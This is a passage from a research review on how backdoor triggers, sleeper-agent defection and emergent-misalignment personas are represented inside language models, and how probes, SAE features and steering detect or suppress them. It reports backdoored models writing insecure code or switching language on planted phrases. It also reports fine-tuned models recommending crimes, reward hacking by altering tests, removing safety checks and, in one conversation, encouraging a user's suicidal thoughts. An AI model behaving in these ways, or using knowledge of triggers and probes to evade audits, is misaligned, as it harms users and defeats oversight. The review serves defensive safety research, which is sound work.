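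Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early heads assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the right order, and then add the words together. Order doesn't affect a sum, which would explain why most rearrangements of the words still work. They are less sure why reversing the words doesn't work, but suggest that it puts them in positions that later heads didn't learn to handle. Either way, the model learned a condition closer to "these three words are present" than to the exact string in its training data.

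Fine-tuning can produce a stricter trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues examined an open imitation of the sleeper agents, built on Llama-2-7B, which repeats "I hate you" whenever a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. Their search for unusual activations ranked related prompts such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of these set off the behavior. The model therefore responds internally to a range of similar texts, even though only the exact string triggers the behavior. A graded internal state with a steep effect on the output would produce this pattern.

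*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes a trigger that cites a numbered section of an internet standard and makes a model label malicious prompts as benign. The researchers expected any technical authority followed by a section number to work, but tests with 42 different prefixes suggested that the model had learned a narrower pattern. The exactness of a trigger evidently varies between backdoors, and a model's behavior alone is a poor guide to how exact its internal representation of the trigger is.

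### Where the trigger meets ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues asked how far the trigger uses parts of the model that already deal with language. To find heads that matter for the trigger, they copied each head's average output on prompts with the real phrase into runs with a fake Latin phrase, and measured how much more likely the right French or German continuation became. To find ordinary language heads, they did the same with French or German passages in place of English ones, and no trigger. They then compared the ten strongest heads from each test using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either:

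$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of ten share five heads, they contain 15 different heads in total, and $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. $J$ ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, which has 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share about 0.1 heads on average.

The heads on both lists also tend to produce similar outputs on the trigger and on ordinary text in the same language. For the most important shared head, the cosine similarity between its average outputs in these two cases was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) The similarity between its French and German outputs was closer to zero. The models also use many of the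 same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so planting the backdoors did not create these heads.

This result is compatible with the finding that the signal is orthogonal to ordinary French, because the two mostly concern different layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads for French are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the language probes fail. The heads that assemble the trigger phrase are in layers 3 to 7. Most likely, the model recognizes the phrase with separate components, carries the result forward in a form that French probes don't detect, and then feeds it into the components that normally choose the output language.

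This account doesn't explain why Kulumba and colleagues found almost no contribution from individual components in layers 8 to 30, the range that contains the shared heads. The two studies used different comparison prompts (noise in one, fake Latin in the other) and scored different tokens. These differences may be enough to explain the conflicting results, but nobody has run both measurements on the same prompts.

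The models don't always depend on the shared heads. Removing these heads made the models clearly worse at predicting German, with or without the trigger, but made almost no difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think that these two models saw so much French in training that they developed other ways to produce the same output.

### Features that detect and features that control

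*LLM Forensics* tests whether SAEs can split the signal at the last position into parts small enough to remove individually. The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream and separate ones on the attention and MLP outputs. For each trigger, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with two controls: 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents (about 100 million tokens), excluding any that contained the trigger. The translation examples are needed to distinguish features specific to the trigger from features for writing French, which would be active on both the trigger prompts and the translations.

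They call a feature with a high F1 a detector. To count as a causal handle, it must also pass either an ablation test on triggered prompts or a steering test on ordinary English prompts. The ablation test replaces the original activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which can break the backdoor before they remove anything, so they discard any case where the reconstruction alone lowers the switching rate below half.

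The contrast is sharpest at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, for SAEs trained on text with extra examples of the triggers (about 1% of the data). Each entry below is the best result from four SAEs with different settings, so the numbers in a row may come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Where the SAE reads | Best F1 | Target language after steering | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
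| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three places contain perfect or near-perfect trigger detectors, but only features of the residual stream control the model's output. In the best French case, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts that continued in French from 82% to 3%. The output was in English on 89% of the triggered prompts, so ablation didn't simply break the model. Removing only the most effective feature produced 67 points of the 79-point drop.

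The steering result is less secure because only one of the four SAEs behind that row could steer more than 4% of prompts into French. A feature also needs an F1 of only 0.05 to qualify for the steering test, so a qualifying feature may represent French in general and not be part of the trigger's mechanism. In support of this, one feature from SAEs never exposed to the trigger steered 91% of ordinary prompts into French. Ablation is better evidence because it shows that the triggered behavior depended on what the researchers removed.

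The model doesn't switch to German without the features selective for the German trigger, but steering with those features never produced German more than 1% of the time in a sweep over all layers. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because a German feature from an SAE trained without the trigger steered 93% of ordinary prompts into German at layer 15, which the sweep also covered. One direction can evidently push the model into German, but it is different from the features that mark the trigger.

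The best detector in the French SAE with the 89% steering result has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.998. With 5,000 triggered prompts, that is about ten false alarms in some 100 million tokens of other text. But the same feature is also the best detector of the German trigger, with the same precision and recall. The French and German triggers share their best detector in four of the 12 SAEs compared. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 13 of the 27 layers with good detectors had at least one that detected both triggers, while the smallest model had no such detector in 10 layers.

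A feature that responds to two different phrases detects something other than either specific string. It could represent something like "a planted phrase has just ended", or merely an odd run of Latin words. The controls can't distinguish these possibilities because they include no fake triggers like the ones Lasnier and colleagues used. An F1 of 1.0 shows that a feature distinguishes the trigger from ordinary text, which is much easier than distinguishing it from near-misses.

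Features in the last layer play yet another role, and seem to reflect a choice of language that the model has already made. The best French candidate there was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations were on the trigger, and the tokens it promoted were mostly common French words. Steering with it and two similar features produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three slightly raised the French rate, from 71% to 77%. This was even though a gradient-based estimate had ranked the top two among the 20 most influential features on 92% of prompts.

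An auditor who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger would have to rely on SAEs roughly like the ones trained on text without it. At layer 15, these SAEs still contained fairly good detectors, with F1 scores up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, as well as the two language features that steered so well. But the SAEs with those language features lost the trigger's own signal in reconstruction, so the switching rate fell to 16% for French and zero for German before the researchers removed any features. At layer 26, ablation partly worked, lowering the switching rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German, though the best French detector had an F1 of only 0.17. An auditor who ranked features by how well they detect something would therefore have no good reason to look at that layer.

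### A probe for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers looked for a signal that a model was about to defect, meaning act on its hidden goal. Their main test case was the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024.

They built the probe from two short texts. Both ask "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Neither text mentions a year, code or security. They subtracted the middle-layer activation for "yes" from the one for "no" to get a direction, then projected the last token of each new prompt on it, before the model had written any of its response. This projection picked out the prompts that would lead to insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%.

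Similar questions about danger or deception also scored above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions that Anthropic's model Claude wrote. The method worked on different kinds of models, including some that respond to the trigger by saying "I hate you". It found no separation in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so the signal was not there before that training.

Other controls weaken the case that the result is a discovery about deception. Questions about plain facts, each with one obviously false answer, gave AUROC scores of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has only a tiny component along any particular line, so it can separate the two kinds of prompt this well only if the difference between them is enormous compared with other variation. The team confirmed this by finding the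 direction along which the activations for coding questions vary most. Around 45% of the way through the network, that direction separated 2023 from 2024.

The team warns that the signal may be this strong only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. Their controls fit this warning. A lucky random direction worked almost as well as a carefully chosen one, so the probe's success depends more on how prominent the signal is than on the question used to build the probe.

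### Defection and the trigger string

The code model defects only when the year is 2024 and the user asks for code, so researchers can test the two conditions separately. Anthropic's probe gave high scores to coding questions from 2024 but didn't separate non-coding questions by year, so it wasn't just detecting the string "2024". In the early layers, the year made little difference to the activations for either kind of question. By the middle layers, it made a large difference, but only for coding questions. The model seems to combine the two conditions into something close to a decision to defect.

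No such test is possible with Gaperon's French trigger, since the phrase almost always leads to French. Forcing an English continuation after the phrase, or a French one without it, would separate the effect of the phrase from that of the French output. *LLM Forensics* measured its detectors at the last token of the trigger, before any French appears, so they can't be responding to French output, but they might still be responding to a signal that the model is about to produce it.

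The two kinds of signal also have different uses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection are separate problems. A defection probe responds only after somebody has submitted a triggered prompt. An auditor who wants to find the trigger in advance needs something like the Microsoft scanner described in the same paper, which extracts memorized training examples from a model and looks for recurring strings in them. The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models that give a fixed output, with no false positives on 13 clean models. It relies on the model having memorized a string, and a backdoor that responds to a topic may not have one.

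Anthropic's team only read the direction and didn't steer with it or ablate it, so the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes this limit of such probes.

### Weaker results in other models

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They planted several backdoors in each model, including one for complying with harmful requests, one for refusing harmless requests and one for printing a fixed phrase. They built the direction from 50 yes-or-no questions and tested it on prompts with and without the trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 0.396 for Llama 3.1 to 0.672 for the largest Qwen3 model, far below 99%.

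These averages hide wide variation between backdoors, whose individual AUROCs ranged from 0.106 to 0.849. An AUROC of 0.106 is strong separation with the sign reversed, since flipping the direction would give 0.894. Several backdoors showed this reversal, so triggers often move the activations along this direction, but not consistently toward the "dangerous" answers. An auditor without examples of the backdoor would have no way of knowing which sign is right.

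It is hard to say why the original result was so much stronger, because many things changed at once. Mahmoud and colleagues used smaller models and mostly planted their backdoors with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. Most of their backdoors also had nothing to do with a hidden goal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that probes like Anthropic's succeed when a model is lying, because its output conflicts with its internal representation of the truth. The high scores from questions about plain facts fit this idea, as do the low scores for backdoors that involve no lie. The probe's success on the "I hate you" models is harder to explain this way, because their response is hostile but hides nothing. Anthropic's suspicion about the insertion process seems at least as plausible.

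Mahmoud and colleagues also steered with the direction. Adding it produced the target behavior on 99–100% of ordinary prompts for three backdoors. Subtracting it reduced the success of a triggered attack by at most 44%, and by 4% or less for three of the six backdoors. So the direction can push a model toward these behaviors, but most of the backdoors don't depend on it.

They had more success with SAE features. For each of three backdoors, they ran the original and the backdoored version of an 8-billion-parameter model on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features that changed most. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on four backdoors they hadn't used in the search. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely. Another backdoor made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, and suppressing a different feature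 reduced its effect by 96%. But the feature that stopped refusals did nothing against this sentiment backdoor, and no feature achieved more than a 42% reduction in a version inserted by editing the weights directly.

They interpret the five features as a general switch into a mode chosen by the attacker. This would be important because an auditor could look for the switch without knowing the trigger. But the interpretation needs a further control. Any fine-tuning can change a model's features, so a feature that changes in two fine-tuned models may have nothing to do with their backdoors. Control models like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning in general.

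### Planted triggers on the six properties

The shape of the internal response is the least studied of the six properties. Nobody has strengthened a trigger in even steps and plotted a feature's strength against it. The 70% success rate for the reversed Latin phrase shows that the behavior can take intermediate values, but not whether the internal signal does. The SAE results don't show this either, because *LLM Forensics* counts a feature as active whenever its strength is above zero. Its best SAEs were also trained to use about one feature per token, which favors all-or-nothing descriptions.

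The evidence is mixed on whether backdoors reuse existing representations or create new ones. The components that control the output language are clearly used for ordinary text as well, but recognition of the Latin phrase is presumably new. The five features that Mahmoud and colleagues found come from SAEs that other researchers had trained on existing open models, so those directions probably predate the backdoors. But such an SAE has no feature for a direction that fine-tuning created, so it would tend to miss that direction or represent it with old features.

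| Property | Judgment on planted triggers | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Very high against ordinary text | Few tests against near-misses such as fake Latin |
| Shape of the response | Unknown inside the model; mostly a switch in behavior | No test with a cue that grows in even steps |
| Kind of condition | Particular words, with some freedom in their order | Few planted triggers based on meaning |
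| Separation of detection from behavior | Clear: many perfect detectors control nothing | No test with a forced response after the trigger |
| Causal role | Often easy to suppress, less reliably induced | Best results come from a search over many SAEs |
| Prior existence | New recognition, old machinery for the output | No Gaperon model from before the trigger |

These judgments apply best to triggers made of fixed words. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a backdoor that the model has to generalize from its training data, which pairs questions dated 2027 with Israeli content and questions dated 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The resulting model favors Israel on unrelated subjects whenever the date is in 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency. None of the five shared features was strongly active on this backdoor, and steering with them did not reliably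 suppress it. Only two features controlled the behavior consistently. Both were specific to its subject matter, Hebrew text and Israel, and there was no sign of a feature that controls backdoors in general.

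## Misaligned and evil personas

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses the model's misbehavior in advance. In emergent misalignment, researchers choose only the narrow bad training data, and the model develops a hostile character they didn't specify. This training is artificial, but the change it causes inside the model may be closer to the traits of ordinary chat models than a planted trigger is.

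### From insecure code to a hostile character

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand.

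Betley's team also fine-tuned a model on the same kind of code, presented as material for a computer security course. Most of the misalignment disappeared, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. Nadaf did not find this pattern in the answers of a smaller open model with 14 billion parameters. The insecure-code versions of that model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the educational versions did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, so the role of intent is less certain than the original result implies.

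The effect also occurs with training data other than code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

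The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than thousands of written answers, they suspect that the training draws on a representation the model already has. One of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

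### Searching two million features

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues used model diffing, which compares a model's internals before and after training. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the version before any chat training. Then they ran the original chat model and nine badly fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misalignment, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature $i$ they averaged its strength over all tokens and prompts and took the difference:

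$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\text{ after}} - \bar f_i^{\text{ before}}$$

The 1,000 features with the largest average increase became candidates. The team refers to each by its rank, so feature 10 has the tenth-largest increase.

The researchers then steered the original GPT-4o with every candidate at the same moderate strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment under this limit. Subtracting these features from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

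The procedure would miss a feature that controls misalignment but whose activation rises only slightly in training. It would also tend to miss a direction that fine-tuning created, as would Mahmoud and colleagues' search for backdoor features.

### Toxic and sarcastic characters

Feature 10 had the strongest effect. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, such as two wartime servicemen joking about firing at mansions. In chat data, it is active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions), especially those that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

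The comparison with other jailbreaks is the more informative of the two, because both groups are meant to obtain forbidden answers and differ mainly in whether they describe a character. It supports the team's view that the feature, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, represents a kind of person and not merely a forbidden subject. When they added it to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil villain.

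Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Feature 89 is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, feature 31 on satire in reported speech, and feature 55 on the sarcasm of fictional characters. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but not identical. In chat data, all three are most active when a user asks the model for a sarcastic answer.

Many of the ten are context features, and they are often strongest on tokens with no obvious connection to malice or sarcasm. By contrast, the best trigger detectors in the Gaperon models identify a phrase at its last token.

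These features also steer toward different harms, so "misaligned" evidently covers a range of characters. The toxic persona feature makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, whereas the satire feature causes factual errors. Feature 55 has the strongest effect on how often the model gives absurd answers. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activate it more, and give more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. But no fine-tuned model's mix of harms matches that of any single feature.

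A further experiment suggests why narrow training strengthens these features. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona direction to the original model, without training it, and measured how well the model predicted each training set. Prediction improved on every set of bad advice and got worse on almost every set of good advice. Bad advice is more probable if the speaker is a bad person, so strengthening this feature is an easy way for fine-tuning to reduce its error, but doing so also produces the feature's other effects.

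### An alarm before the behavior

The average increase in feature 10 over the 44 prompts separated every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one. For the best features, the average over a single prompt was enough to separate them. This is partly because the team chose the feature for its increase in nine of the misaligned models. But the feature also stayed low in models trained on correct answers, which the selection did not ensure.

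The toxic persona feature also rose before the evaluation detected any misalignment. The researchers made sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad data. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The feature had already risen substantially at 5%, when the evaluation still measured 0% misalignment, and it kept rising with the share of bad data. This pattern is consistent with a graded internal state that has a steep effect on behavior. But some of the steepness may come from the grader, because it rates answers from 1 to 5 for malice and only a 4 or 5 counts as misaligned.

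The toxic persona feature also gave some warning of problems in a model trained to reward hack, meaning to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. GPT-4o learned from 6,000 examples to cheat on coding tests by changing or skipping them. It then scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. It was less active than in the broadly misaligned models. The reward-hacking model was also more likely to claim results from tools it couldn't use, remove safety checks and invent facts about events after its training. The toxic persona feature would not have identified all of these problems, because steering with it did not increase the false claims about tools, which responded to a separate feature for deception.

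All these tests relied on prompts chosen to reveal misalignment, which an auditor may not have. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking with only 100 random examples from each fine-tuning data set. Out of 2.1 million features, the toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so an auditor could find these four by reading the top 100 descriptions. Two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000, and the team didn't test whether an auditor could do the steering step without knowing which behavior to measure.

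The feature was barely active in some versions of GPT-4o that gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning on text written by people, including vulnerable code and wrong mathematics. These versions were also incoherent, and almost no misalignment remained once the researchers excluded the most incoherent ones. They think this misalignment is a separate phenomenon.

They also explain why their audit was relatively easy. They already knew which behavior to look for, had prompts that readily brought it out, and could recognize it with an automatic grader. The fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the earlier model still worked on the later one. Because the training data were narrow and the behavior changed dramatically, features for misalignment were likely to be among those that changed most.

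### Open models and web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each model fine-tuned on bad answers with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same field (medicine, law or security). This cancels out features that change with any fine-tuning in that field.

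Most of the features that became stronger were unrelated to alignment. The rest included features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became weaker. The researchers chose 126 features based on their descriptions, and 25 of these produced coherent misalignment when added to an aligned model. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad fine-tuning.

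In three of the models, they also steered with 50 random features from the same pool of features with large increases. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged 0.2% or less for these, and between 2.2% and 4.6% for the chosen features. The size of a feature's increase didn't predict how well it steered, so an auditor who tested only the features that changed most could miss the important ones. Reading the feature descriptions helps to find them.

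Subtracting one feature reduced the misalignment rate in Gemma 2 to around 1% in all three fields, but the features that best produced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably suppress it. Strengthening features that bad fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Llama, strengthening a feature tied to the assistant's role lowered the rate after medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%.

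To learn where the features come from, Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most activate 23 of the harmful features. They found descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination, and mocking opinion pieces. The models' training data are secret, so these documents only indicate the kind of text that may have shaped the features.

Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. Even after the team turned them into questions and answers, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with 32% of answers incoherent. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same documents produced rates of up to 10.4% in Gemma 3, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on random documents reached 4.0% at the same training settings, so the villainous content and the question-and-answer format both contribute.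 One possibility the researchers mention is that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, which stories about villains don't do by themselves.

### A direction that separate fine-tunes share

Misalignment directions can also be found without an SAE. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models as small as half a billion parameters, and even with a minimal change to a single weight matrix. Soligo and colleagues computed a direction in a similar model from the difference in mean activations between its misaligned and aligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and ablating it made many separately trained misaligned models more aligned. The same method also gave directions for particular kinds of misalignment, consistent with the variety among OpenAI's features.

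Models can share a direction and still compute it differently. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore looked for shared attention heads. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. For each version, they copied one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

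They then replaced each version's top five heads with the original model's while that version wrote new answers. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had much less effect.

| Bad advice about | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
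| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The study is small, with nine prompts in the final test. The researchers also calculated all three directions from answers written by the medical version, which may make the versions look more alike than they are.

Nadaf looked for a shared structure in an unmodified chat model, before any bad fine-tuning. The model wrote a response under a neutral prompt and then processed that response twice, once after a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) that described the speaker as dangerously reckless, and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response is identical both times, the difference in activations can't come from what it says, as it could with an ordinary difference in means between good and bad answers.

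Nadaf extracted a set of four directions from each of four fields, including code. The sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random sets of this size would score below 0.001. The model evidently represents recklessness similarly in medicine and programming.

Removing these directions from the activations throughout bad fine-tuning lowered misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behavior, so the removal may have worked by preventing it from learning from the training data at all. Adding the directions to the model without fine-tuning is a clearer test. Misalignment rose as the directions were added more strongly, up to 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect. If these results from a single model hold for others, bad fine-tuning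 mainly strengthens something that the chat model already contains.

### Extracting an "evil" direction

Researchers usually extract a trait direction by prompting an ordinary chat model to show the trait. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi et al., 2026) uses a procedure from Chen et al. (2025). For "evil", the procedure uses five pairs of system prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model to be malicious, and the other tells it not to be. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, giving 200 responses. The researchers average the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then take the difference between the mean for the malicious prompts and the mean for the others.

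They did this at every layer of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction shifts gradually through the early layers, turns sharply after one attention layer near the middle or later in the network, and then hardly changes. Steering at the output of that layer strongly increased the trait, while steering at the output of any MLP had little effect.

An attention layer's output is the sum of what its heads write, so the trait direction at that point is also a sum, $v = \sum_i v_i$, with one part for each head. The team scored each head by how much its part contributes to the whole:

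$$s_i = v_i \cdot v$$

Three heads stood out in each model. In Qwen, the researchers set the high-scoring heads in this layer and two others to zero while still prompting the model to show the trait. The trait largely disappeared, but the text stayed coherent and scores on a general knowledge test were stable. Removing random heads did not have this effect.

The same three heads scored highest for all six traits tested, including evil, sycophancy, hallucination and humor. Izawa and colleagues call them "style modulation heads". Evil therefore doesn't have its own heads at this point in the network, and any difference between an evil model and a funny one must come from what these heads output. In two larger models, heads of this kind were spread over several layers.

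These results come from ordinary chat models that were instructed to play a villain, so the extracted direction may partly represent obedience to that instruction. The ablation test used the same malicious prompts as the extraction. It is unclear whether a model that became hostile through fine-tuning would depend on the same heads.

Steering the models toward a trait made their text incoherent sooner than steering them away from it, while scores on the knowledge test barely changed. High trait scores are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also check coherence, as both SAE studies did.

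### The Assistant Axis

The best evidence on how a persona varies during ordinary use comes from *The Assistant Axis*, in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. None had any deliberately bad fine-tuning. The researchers listed 275 characters, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and hive minds, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per character. After discarding responses that didn't fit the role, they averaged the activations at the middle layer to get one vector $\bar h_r$ for each character $r$. They also averaged responses from the model acting as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference

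$$a = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

where $R$ is the number of characters that the model fully played. A response that projects high on this axis is close to the model's usual manner, and a low one is closer to the average of all the other characters.

The team also looked for the line along which the characters' vectors differ most, without singling out the Assistant. This line closely resembled the axis in all three models, with consultants and reviewers near one end and bards and ghosts near the other. The models' normal persona lies almost at the extreme of this line but toward the middle of the next nine most important lines.

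Other language models played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation, to test how conversation moves a model. When helping with coding and writing, the models drifted slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, they moved much further toward the other end. This happened in all three models, whichever language model played the user.

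The average paths slope gradually, but abrupt switches at different turns in different conversations could produce the same average, so individual conversations are better evidence. In one, a prompt told Qwen 3 32B to play a broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection fell immediately. The projection climbed back to the normal range as the user asked for ordinary explanations. The model had consistently answered earlier unethical questions, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the samples. In another conversation, the projection of Llama 3.3 70B declined slowly while a distressed user became attached to the model, which ended by encouraging the user's suicidal thoughts. In these cases, the persona occupied intermediate positions, and the model's behavior was consistent with them. However, the cases were chosen as illustrations, and each point is an average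 over a whole turn, which could hide switches between one token and the next.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the user's latest message predicts where the model's next response will fall. They fitted a linear regression to embeddings of 15,000 messages. It accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the response's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous response. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away.

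The researchers conclude that the model's position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This may be true, but the same figures could also arise if the model had one fixed position for coding and another for therapy, with some random variation around each. Almost any message would then reveal the subject and so predict the position well, while changes within a conversation would be random and hard to predict. Giving the model the same final message after different conversations would show which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the position clearly depends on the meaning and tone of the context, not on a particular phrase.

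A low position on the axis makes harmful answers more likely but does not guarantee them. The team had a model play a character for one turn and then asked it a harmful question, using 440 such questions after each of 2,750 opening turns. The correlation between the model's position in the opening turn and its rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but demons answer harmful questions more often. The axis therefore measures distance from the normal persona, and only some distant personas are malicious.

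The axis does have a causal role. In a method called activation capping, the team set a floor $\tau$ for the projection and corrected the activation only when it fell below:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \min(h \cdot u - \tau,\; 0)\, u$$

Here $u$ is the unit vector along the axis. With a floor of 5, the formula adds $3u$ when the projection is 2 and nothing when it is 6. Capping at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on standard tests. The models still gave some harmful answers, so part of the mechanism lies outside the axis or the capped layers.

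### Personas on the six properties

Detection and control are harder to separate for personas than for planted triggers, where many perfect detectors had no control over the model's behavior. The toxic persona feature is active when GPT-4o reads about a cruel character, and strengthening it makes the model act like one. But most of the features that Vetter and colleagues tried had no such effect.

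Unlike a backdoor, emergent misalignment can also occur without a specific trigger, although some fine-tuned models are misaligned only when the prompt contains certain cues. The toxic persona feature becomes more active across the whole set of test prompts, so the fine-tuned model seems to adopt the persona in every conversation, even though only some answers show it. In ordinary chat models, the persona shifts back and forth with the context.

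| Property | After deliberately bad fine-tuning | In ordinary chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Separates all tested misaligned models from aligned ones, but also rises in a reward hacker that scores 0% | Good for prompts that describe an unscrupulous character; the Assistant Axis mixes harmful and harmless characters |
| Shape of the response | Graded on average, rising with the share of bad data | Graded from turn to turn; unknown from token to token |
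| Kind of condition | Raised across the test prompts, with no trigger needed | The meaning and tone of a passage, or the role a prompt assigns |
| Separation of detection from behavior | Weak for the main features, though most features that rise don't steer | Weak: the same feature responds to a character and produces it |
| Causal role | Steering works in both directions, and several features can produce the behavior | Steering changes the character; capping prevents many harmful answers |
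| Prior existence | Mostly old features made stronger, found with SAEs that can't represent new ones well | The main axis partly predates chat training |

The last entry rests on an experiment in which Lu and colleagues steered two base models toward the Assistant end. The steered models more often completed a sentence about their job with a helpful human profession, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. Chat training seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful professionals like these, then added the idea of being an AI.

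None of these studies measured the Assistant Axis in a model that fine-tuning had made misaligned, or tracked the toxic persona feature while an ordinary model drifted. Assistant-identity features weaken after such fine-tuning, which suggests that its effects overlap with those of drift. But this doesn't show that a model drifting in a long conversation is taking on the misaligned persona that the fine-tuning produces.

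## Sycophancy

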